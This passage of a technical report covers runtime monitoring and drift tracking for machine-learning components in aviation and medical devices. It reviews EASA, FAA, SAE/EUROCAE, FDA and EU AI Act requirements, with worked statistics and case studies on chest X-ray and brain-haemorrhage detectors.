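### The four monitoring objectives

**EXP-04** requires an indication of confidence in the constituent's output, based on measurements or on a quantified uncertainty. The developer first has to decide where the constituent ends. Its output is a bounding box if it contains only the detector, but if it also includes the geometric calculation that follows, its output is the aircraft's position and confidence in the box is not enough.

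In the earlier example of a size check, the runway appeared 60 pixels wide from 1,500 metres. From 5,000 metres it would appear 18 pixels wide. If the system overestimates the width by two pixels, it underestimates the distance by about 50 metres at 1,500 metres and by 500 metres at 5,000 metres. A confidence indication for the position must account for this difference.

**EXP-05** requires the system to monitor that its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution. An ODD monitor can check the range of each parameter for every image. Distribution is harder to check because the objective can be read in two ways. It could mean that each image should resemble the training data, which an OOD monitor can check, at least roughly. It could also mean that conditions should occur about as often as the developers assumed. If they assumed that 5 percent of landings would take place at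 dusk but 30 percent do, every landing may be within range while the distribution is wrong. The team would need records from many flights to detect this, because a single image can't show how often a condition occurs.

EXP-05 also refers to boundaries within which the component's performance is guaranteed. Limits set partly by engineering judgement, as in DLR's landing-site tests, would therefore need performance measurements to support them.

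**EXP-06** requires monitoring whether outputs stay within the component's specified performance boundaries. Since nobody can measure accuracy in flight, the developer has to choose a substitute, such as comparing the camera-based position with satellite navigation, and show how well it detects real errors.

**EXP-07** requires the system to check the confidence from EXP-04 against a specified level. This level is an alarm threshold, and EASA does not set its value. EASA explains that a system's decisions may not always be reliable, and that explanations should include the confidence level where needed.

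### What the aircraft must record

EXP-08 requires the system to record the results of the three kinds of monitoring. EXP-09 covers the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interaction with the pilot afterwards, along with the means to retrieve that data. EASA distinguishes three uses:

| Use | Who uses the data | Example | Crash-protected memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe use in daily operation | The airline or other operator | A flight data monitoring programme | Not required |
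| Continuous safety assessment | The company that sought approval | Checking whether inputs have moved away from the ODD assumptions | Not required |
| Accident or incident investigation | Official safety investigators | Reconstructing the sequence of events | Expected if the system is airborne |

The monitoring guidance is most detailed on recording. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue for as long as the system operates. Engineers should be able to use the record to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation, to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during it and, where possible, before it, and to study longer trends. For accident investigations, the record may have to include the pilot's conversations or images of the pilot's workstation.

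These duties require a lot of storage when the sensor is a camera. If each image has 5 million pixels at three bytes each, a one-minute approach at 15 images per second produces 13.5 gigabytes. Twenty monitor values per image, at four bytes each, would take only 72 kilobytes. Recording the values alone would show when an alarm sounded but not what was in the images.

Saving images only after an alarm would also be a mistake, because the team would have no images of the errors that the monitor missed. Compressing the images reduces the amount of data, but the detector may produce a different output when an investigator reruns it on a compressed image. The team could avoid this by giving the detector the same compressed images in flight, provided that they had trained and tested it on such images.

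### What the runway team must still decide

The six questions applied to the road-vehicle standards show where the developer's work remains:

| Question | What EXP-04 to EXP-09 settle | What the runway team decides |
|---|---|---|
| What to observe | Inputs, outputs and confidence | Which conditions to measure, and how to detect fog without a weather sensor |
| Metric | Confidence must rest on measurements or quantified uncertainty | Whether to use the detector's score, the spread of repeated runs or a conformal margin |
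| Threshold | The developer must specify limits | Every value |
| Reliability of the monitor | No target | How many errors it must catch, and how many correct outputs it may reject |
| Response | No required action | Whether to wait for the next image, switch to another position source or abandon the landing |
| Evidence | The contents of the operational record | How many labelled errors are enough to test the monitor |

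EASA describes Issue 2 as a first set of usable objectives, not "definitive or detailed guidance", and acknowledges that current technology may not meet some of them. Werner and colleagues likewise find that EASA sets high-level objectives but offers limited help in meeting them.

The most important omission from the guidance is a reliability target. Dario and colleagues' three monitors provide much of the monitoring that EASA describes, but they only slightly lowered the error rate among accepted images. A team could therefore have every required kind of monitor and still have an unsafe landing system.

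Other parts of Issue 2 cover safety assessment and ways to reduce the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain the model. The team should use those parts to derive its reliability target and its response to alarms, then use these to set the limits for EXP-05 to EXP-07. If it sets the limits first, it may choose whatever its monitor can achieve.

### European rules in preparation

Issue 2 is guidance, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a certification review item, a document that records how an applicant will show compliance. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* also draws on EASA's framework and describes existing specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for ML.

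EASA is now turning the framework into rules. It sorts systems into three main levels: Level 1 assists people, Level 2 can act under their oversight, and Level 3 has more independent authority. The documents stood as follows in early December 2026, with the status of the two rule proposals as last reported in September:

| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Levels 1 and 2; mainly supervised learning | Published in March 2024; guidance |
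| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | General standards for Levels 1 and 2 | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; responses pending |
| Second proposal | Application to individual areas of aviation | Planned for 2026; not yet out in September |
| Proposed Issue 3 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
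| ARP6983/ED-324 | Supervised learning, up to DAL C | Draft; publication due on 31 December 2026 |

EASA explains that NPA 2025-07 responds to the section of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. That section covers record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, so the recording duties have a clear counterpart in law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the second proposal will link these standards to existing aviation rules.

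The terms of reference for this work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 2 as its basis. Developers can therefore expect the monitoring and recording duties to remain in some form, though perhaps under different headings. EASA's presentation on the proposal kept some of the concept paper's ethics objectives unchanged and moved others to human factors or explainability. A team should link its evidence to the substance of each objective, so that it does not have to rebuild its safety case if EASA renumbers the objectives.

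Proposed Issue 3 changes the problem more than the proposed rules do. EASA (2026) describes Level 3 operations in which the human may be remote or absent. No pilot is then there to read a confidence indication, so the system itself must act when confidence is too low. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, makes the monitor harder to evaluate because a single steering command often has no right answer to compare it with. The team may have to judge the monitor by how whole flights turn out instead of by counting wrong outputs.

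EASA still does not prescribe a monitoring method. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants in early discussions how they detect and manage degraded performance, drift and unexpected behaviour. It set no criteria for an acceptable answer.

### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

Detailed methods may come from ARP6983/ED-324, which the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together. Their joint committee began work in 2019 and includes regulators. If EASA and the FAA both recognise the result, it could do for ML what DO-178C does for conventional software.

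The first version of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* covers models that are trained on labelled data before release and do not change in service. It excludes human factors and information security, according to the committee's 2025 presentation to the FAA, so developers will need other guidance for explanations to pilots. Its limit of Development Assurance Level (DAL) C also excludes a landing system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

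The draft shares EASA's learning assurance approach and W-shaped process. It concentrates on development, from data quality and training to verification and integration. Issue 2 adds explicit requirements for the system in flight, so a team that follows the draft should keep EXP-04 to EXP-09 as a separate checklist. The committee's presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This distinction suits the decision to release a model, but even a qualified model will be wrong about some images, so a runtime monitor is needed.

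Publication has been delayed. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now targets the end of December, and mid-2027 for the supporting information and worked examples. The examples may be the most useful part for someone building a monitor.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries that the standard may not be ready in time to support its rules. The FAA objects that the standard emphasises the development process more than the finished model.

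### The FAA's position

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. It agrees on conditions with each applicant in an issue paper, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and gives learning systems lower priority.

An early example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is DAL D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its ODD, and its training data and process, and reported test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA accepted this kind of evidence but did not relax the assurance requirements. A neural network can therefore pass through the existing process, but this example is a weak precedent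 for a detector that guides an aircraft's landing.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has set out six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements for the finished model. The examples below are illustrations for the runway detector:

| Characteristic | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Precision | Predicted boxes match the labels in the development data to within a set distance |
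| Behaviour | The box lies on the runway inside the ODD, and the effects outside it are known |
| Expected error | The error rate on new images stays below a limit derived from the hazard |
| Level of confidence | The team states the statistical confidence behind that estimate |
| Sensitivity | A small change in brightness moves the box by no more than a few pixels |
| Data completeness | Images cover the whole landing cone |

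These are closer to measurable targets than EASA's monitoring objectives, but they apply to the model rather than the monitor. The FAA also defines unintended behaviour as what the model does outside its ODD, so a box on a taxiway in clear daylight is part of the expected error. An ODD monitor guards against unintended behaviour, but only a monitor that checks individual outputs can catch such a box.

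The FAA roadmap includes in-service monitoring in the existing programme for continued operational safety, but treats runtime assurance, the approach behind Simplex and ASTM's pattern, as a research topic. The roadmap raises the questions of whether designers built the evaluation model correctly, how confident they can be in the backup, and why a backup that can guarantee safety is not the primary system.

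A landing system's backup can be safe even if it makes the aircraft climb away instead of landing it. The designer must still show that the aircraft can climb away when the alarm sounds.

For critical functions, the FAA and NASA are studying an approach called Overarching Properties. The developer argues that the specified behaviour is what users need (intent), that the system delivers it (correctness), and that anything else the system does is harmless (innocuity). The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show for AI. A runtime monitor could support the argument for innocuity if the team has measured how many harmful outputs the monitor misses. The 2026 US report on runway alignment applies these properties to a DAL A system, but the work is research and not an approval.

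In 2024 the FAA thought that methods for highly critical learned systems, harmonised with other authorities, might be possible in three to five years. It planned position papers on particular uses for early 2026 but set no date for formal advisory circulars. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also a US report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. An applicant in the United States will therefore probably have to negotiate the monitor's metric, threshold and evidence for each project.

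## Monitoring performance after release

Approval is based on tests run before release, but scanners, patients, airports and weather keep changing afterwards. A runtime monitor checks each output as the model produces it. Tracking performance is a separate task, in which a team collects results over weeks or months to see whether the model is still as accurate as it was in testing.

### Checking one output and tracking many

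Suppose image brightness averaged 0.50 in the test data, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A single image with a brightness of 0.46 is ordinary, and a runtime monitor should accept it. But if 100 independent images average 0.46 on one day, something has probably changed, because the standard deviation of such an average is only 0.01. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, raises an alarm when the daily average is more than three standard deviations from its usual value (here, below 0.47 or above 0.53). False alarms occur about once a year.

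*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024) applies statistical process control to CT scans and chest X-rays. In simulations of 60 days with 100 images a day, the method detected a change from adults' to children's X-rays and a change from one hospital's data to another's. Both changes were large and sudden, and slower ones are harder to detect.

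Checking individual outputs and tracking performance over time can't replace each other. If a detector starts to miss 15 percent of cases instead of 10, and does so with high confidence, no single output reveals the change. Tracking can reveal it, but too late for the patients whose cases the detector missed in the meantime.

### Input drift and concept drift

The probability of seeing input x with right answer y is P(x) × P(y|x), and either factor can change. Input drift changes P(x), for example when an airline adds snowy airports to its network. Concept drift changes P(y|x), the relation between an input and its right answer. For example, if an airport turns an old runway into a taxiway, the view from the air may barely change at first, but the detector should no longer draw a box around it.

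Terms vary between authors and sometimes within a single paper. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and practitioner sources, uses "label drift" in one place for a change in the model's predictions and in another for a change in the true answers. A team can always measure the first, but needs labelled cases to measure the second.

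Tests for input drift compare recent inputs with a reference sample:

| Data | Common test | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| One number, such as brightness | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | The largest gap between the samples' cumulative curves |
| A category, such as scanner maker | Chi-squared | Observed and expected counts in each category |
| A long list of image features | Maximum mean discrepancy | Similarity within each sample and between the samples |

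For two samples of n images each, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test signals drift at the usual 5 percent level if the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That threshold is 0.086 for 500 images and 0.030 for 4,000. If the share of images below a certain brightness rises from 20 to 25 percent, the test will probably detect the change with 4,000 images per sample but probably not with 500. With a million images per sample, the threshold drops to 0.002, and the test will flag changes too small to matter. The team should therefore decide how large a change is worth investigating.

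These tests cannot detect pure concept drift. If P(x) stays the same, so does the distribution of the model's outputs, no matter how many of them have become wrong. To detect this drift, the team has to compare outputs with correct answers and test whether the error rate has risen.

### When the right answer arrives late or never

A radiologist's report on a brain scan may be ready within hours, but confirming a model's cancer prediction may take years, and may never happen if the patient moves away. After a flight, engineers of a landing system can work out where the box should have been if the aircraft recorded its images and an accurate track.

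The model can also change the outcome that the team later uses to check it. Suppose it warns that a patient will deteriorate, doctors step in, and the patient recovers. The record then looks like a false alarm even though the warning was right. Naveed and colleagues list this among the inherent limits of monitoring, because it makes true performance hard to establish even with complete records.

### How many cases reveal a drop from 90 to 85 percent

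Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a device correctly identifies. Suppose a device had a sensitivity of p₀ = 0.90 in testing, and the hospital wants to notice if it drops to p₁ = 0.85. The number of patients with the condition that it needs is about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]² ≈ 253.

The constant 1.645 allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop. The device should miss about 25 of the 253 patients at 90 percent sensitivity and about 38 at 85 percent, and the alarm goes off at 34 misses.

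Only patients who have the condition count towards the 253, so the workload depends on how common the condition is:

| Share of patients with the condition | Scans to label | Time at 40 scans a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 840 | 3 weeks |
| 15% | about 1,690 | 6 weeks |
| 5% | about 5,060 | 18 weeks |

If each label takes another three months to arrive, the wait grows by three months. The hospital also has to label scans that the device marked clear, because checking only the flagged scans would show how many alarms were justified but not which cases the device missed.

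The calculation treats the original 90 percent as exactly known. If that figure comes from a test of similar size, the hospital needs about 540 patients with the condition in each of the two samples.

Repeating the test every month raises the chance of at least one false alarm in a year to 46 percent, if the twelve tests are independent and each has a 5 percent false-alarm rate. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by updating one running score. It adds ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405 for every missed patient, subtracts 0.057 for every patient found, and never lets the score go below zero. With an alarm limit of 4, the chart detects the drop after roughly 260 patients with the condition and gives a false alarm about once in 5,000.

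Sensitivity can also drop in only one part of the hospital. If it falls to 85 percent on a scanner that handles a fifth of the patients, overall sensitivity falls by only one percentage point. Detecting that drop in the pooled data takes about 5,700 patients with the condition. With a separate count for each scanner, detection takes only 253 such patients from the affected scanner, or about 1,265 across the hospital, though each additional count adds false alarms.

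### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Because labels are slow and expensive to obtain, several groups have studied whether tests on the input data can give an earlier warning. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from 78,542 patients at a Canadian hospital system. They used a classifier for 14 findings, such as pneumonia.

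The team compared three drift tests that need no labels. One used 512 features from an autoencoder, one used the classifier's 14 outputs, and one combined the two. To track the arrival of COVID-19, they repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from a later one.

The classifier's average AUROC hardly changed during the first wave of the pandemic. The combined test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with some delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that stable accuracy figures do not show that the inputs have stayed the same.

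The result may mean that the classifier coped with the new patients and the alarm prompted an unnecessary check. It may also mean that the AUROC missed a problem. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC could not show whether the classifier was overlooking it. In addition, software generated the labels from the radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have changed how those reports were written. An alarm is useful in such a case as long as the team treats it as a reason to label a sample, not as proof of failure.

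In a second experiment, the team replaced part of a sample with patients from one group and increased that part until the combined test detected it:

| Patients added | Images in each sample | Added share at which the test detected drift |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 4,000 | 5% |
| Aged 65 or over | 4,000 | 30% |
| Inpatients | 4,000 | 30% |
| Men | 4,000 | 40% |
| Men | 500 | Not detected at up to 50% |

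A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and even then it could miss a large change in its older patients. When the mix of hospital sites changed, overall accuracy measures moved by less than 3 percent, while scores for individual findings moved more. Tracking each finding separately is therefore more informative, though Kore and colleagues found those scores very noisy.

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023), by contrast, found that when a model was tested on X-rays from a different equipment maker, age group or department, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected drift and the AUROC fell. The change of equipment had the strongest effect. Kore and colleagues had kept only images from the ten most common devices, so they may have removed much of the drift most likely to harm a model.

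Drift tests are useful even when a hospital labels cases. Suppose a device errs on 10 percent of men and 20 percent of women. Each month the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women, which matches its mix of patients, and measures an error rate of 11 percent. If the mix of patients reverses, the true rate rises to 19 percent, but the hospital will still measure 11 percent if it keeps checking 90 men and 10 women. Kore and colleagues recommend drift detection partly to show when such a sample no longer represents the patients.

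### Monitoring a commercial product from outside

Hospitals usually buy a finished product and cannot see inside it. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested a monitor for this situation at Stanford. The product, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), looks for bleeding in brain scans. The team trained five networks of its own for the same task and counted how many agreed with the product on each of 2,919 scans:

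| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

If any disagreement counts as an alarm, the monitor caught 454 of the 592 errors, or 77 percent. Rejecting the same number of scans at random would have caught about 264. The error rate fell from 20 percent on all scans to 8.5 percent on those with no disagreement. The monitor did far better than the three runway monitors, but almost two thirds of its alarms were for correct answers. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about 530 of the 592 errors were haemorrhages the product had missed.

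The team therefore set stricter rules for telling a radiologist to distrust a result. The benefit depended on how common haemorrhage was. For scans that the product marked as clear, the alarms improved accuracy by 3.4 percent when 30 percent of patients had a haemorrhage, with false alarms on 1.1 percent of scans. When 5 percent had one, accuracy improved by 0.41 percent, with false alarms on 1.4 percent of scans. So a hospital may need different rules for its emergency department and its outpatient clinic.

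The same networks could track the product over time without labels. All five agreed with the product on 55 percent of scans. With 1,000 scans a month, a fall to 50 percent would be more than three standard deviations, so it would be noticeable immediately. The Stanford researchers propose this use but did not test it. Such a fall could mean that either the product or the networks had become worse, and agreement would stay high if a new scanner caused the product and all the networks to make the same errors.

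The Canadian and Stanford teams both worked with archived images. Evidence from devices in everyday use should grow. ECRI (2026), a US non-profit organisation for safer healthcare, announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop the method. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who may take a device offline. The second decision is easy to overlook, and without it a device may stay in use for weeks after an alarm while people discuss what to do.

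### What the literature on monitoring covers

Naveed and colleagues selected 100 academic and 36 practitioner sources from more than 9,000 search results. Practitioners wrote more about declining performance and data drift, while academics wrote more about safety violations. Practitioners also mentioned the scarcity of labels more often (8 percent against 3 percent), and the reviewers suggest that academics often assume labels are available.

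There is little evidence that the methods work outside the laboratory. About 53 percent of the sources report tests in experiments, simulations or similar academic studies, and another 24 percent offer a proposal with little or no evaluation. Only 13 percent report an evaluation in industry. Nearly 70 percent of the practitioner sources mention no limitations, perhaps because many describe a product that the publisher sells.

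The review also found that engineers tend to choose what to monitor from past incidents, intuition or trial and error. Heyn's interviewees described the same practice for runtime monitors. Naveed and colleagues recommend standard ways to specify what a monitor should measure, when it should raise an alarm and who should respond. They also recommend automated help in choosing thresholds.

The percentages are based on published work, which may differ from what companies do. The reviewers excluded all work on large language models and papers that only present a new drift test. Their search ended in early 2025.

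### US guidance on medical devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance that covers devices from design to maintenance, with a section on performance monitoring. Manufacturers may depart from its recommendations if their approach satisfies the law. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA made the final version a top priority for fiscal year 2027. In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for views on postmarket monitoring of devices that use generative AI.

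The rules for updating a model are more developed. The FDA published the final version of its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in August 2025. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and what effects it expects. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without new applications (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other changes may still need an application.

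This removes a reason to leave a deteriorating model in service. It also requires the manufacturer to decide before release what evidence will justify an update, which is a good time to set the sample sizes and alarm limits for tracking.

This approach has no general numerical answer to any of the six questions used to judge the road-vehicle standards. For each device, the manufacturer proposes what to measure and how to respond, and the FDA reviews the proposal.

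### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns monitoring into a legal duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components of products among them and gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The Act calls the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Its articles answer the six questions as follows:

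| Question | What the Act settles | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| What to observe | Events that reveal risks or help to follow the system in use (Article 12); performance throughout its life (Article 72) | Which events and measurements |
| Metric | The instructions must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it (Article 15) | The measure |
| Threshold | No value | Every value |
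| Reliability of the monitor | No target | How many errors it may miss |
| Response | A person can disregard the output or stop the system (Article 14); the deployer suspends use if it sees a serious risk (Article 26) | When an alarm should lead to either |
| Evidence | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26); a documented monitoring plan (Article 72) | How much data is enough |

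The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. If the correct answer is not known until a year after the model's output, a provider that keeps logs for only six months will have deleted the output it needs to compare with that answer.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people notice unexpected performance and stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. Awareness may not be enough, because many clinicians in the experiments followed wrong advice even when they could see an explanation. A provider that relies on human oversight should therefore measure how often its users catch the system's errors.

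EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to amendments to the Act in June 2026. The Commission can now limit the Act's application to medical devices where the law on those devices already contains similar requirements for AI. Machinery no longer falls directly under the Act, and the Commission can add the corresponding requirements to machinery law instead. Cars and aircraft already had a similar arrangement, so the duties in the table do not apply directly to a runway detector.

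Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have applied from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Manufacturers can check the date for their product in the published amendment.

One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late. A company that follows such a standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline, and in October they adopted special measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. One of the planned standards deals with logging. Until the EU lists the standards, a provider has to argue directly from the Act that its monitoring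 is adequate.

### From a finding back to the specification

An alarm from a drift test should lead first to a check of the equipment and software, since a changed file format can look like a new kind of patient. If the data are sound, the team labels a recent sample and compares the error rate with the original one in each important condition. What it changes next depends on the result:

| Inputs | Error rate | Likely change |
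|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | Add the new conditions to the test data, and extend the ODD if the evidence supports it |
| Changed | Higher | Exclude the new conditions from the ODD at once, then collect data from them |
| Unchanged | Higher | Check whether the right answer has changed, then correct the labels and retrain |
| Unchanged | Unchanged, but more alarms | Look for a fault or a recent change in the monitor |

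Suppose the runway detector's errors double at three airports, all of which have installed brighter runway lights, and the ODD does not mention lighting. The team should add lighting to the list of parameters, find the intensity at which errors rise, and give the ODD monitor a way to recognise those airports. It should also revise the hazard analysis and the safety case, which both assumed the list was complete.

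Images that raised an alarm are a convenient source of new training data, but labellers should also receive a random sample of accepted images, so that the data can include errors the monitor missed.

### How retraining can invalidate a monitor

Retraining can break a monitor even if the model's answers stay the same. In many networks, a neuron's value can double while its weight in the next layer halves, which leaves every output unchanged. In the earlier box abstraction example, the monitor accepted a detection with the features (1.3, 4.8). If the first feature doubles, the same detection has the features (2.6, 4.8), which lie outside both boxes, so the monitor raises a false alarm.

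In practice the answers change too, and so do the errors. The simulated driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues showed that a better-trained network can leave a larger share of its crashes beyond the monitor's reach. How much work each monitor needs after retraining depends on how closely it is tied to the model:

| Monitor | What to do after retraining |
|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Keep the rules, but check that the limits match the conditions in which the new model fails |
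| OOD monitor | Refit it if the training data changed |
| Confidence threshold or conformal margin | Calibrate it again on new held-out data |
| Boxes or distances in feature space | Rebuild them from the new model's features |
| Learned failure predictor | Retrain it on the new model's errors |
| Drift test on the model's outputs | Collect a new reference sample |

All of them then need a new test on the new model's errors. A manufacturer that lists retraining in its change control plan should list this work there too.

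A supplier's update can also make a monitor outside the product unreliable. The Stanford team chose its rules based on the product's accuracy at each level of agreement, which an update could change without the hospital knowing, unless the purchase contract requires notice. If the hospital is notified, the team that maintains the monitor can release the model, monitor and thresholds under a single version number, so that anyone who restores an earlier model also restores the matching monitor.
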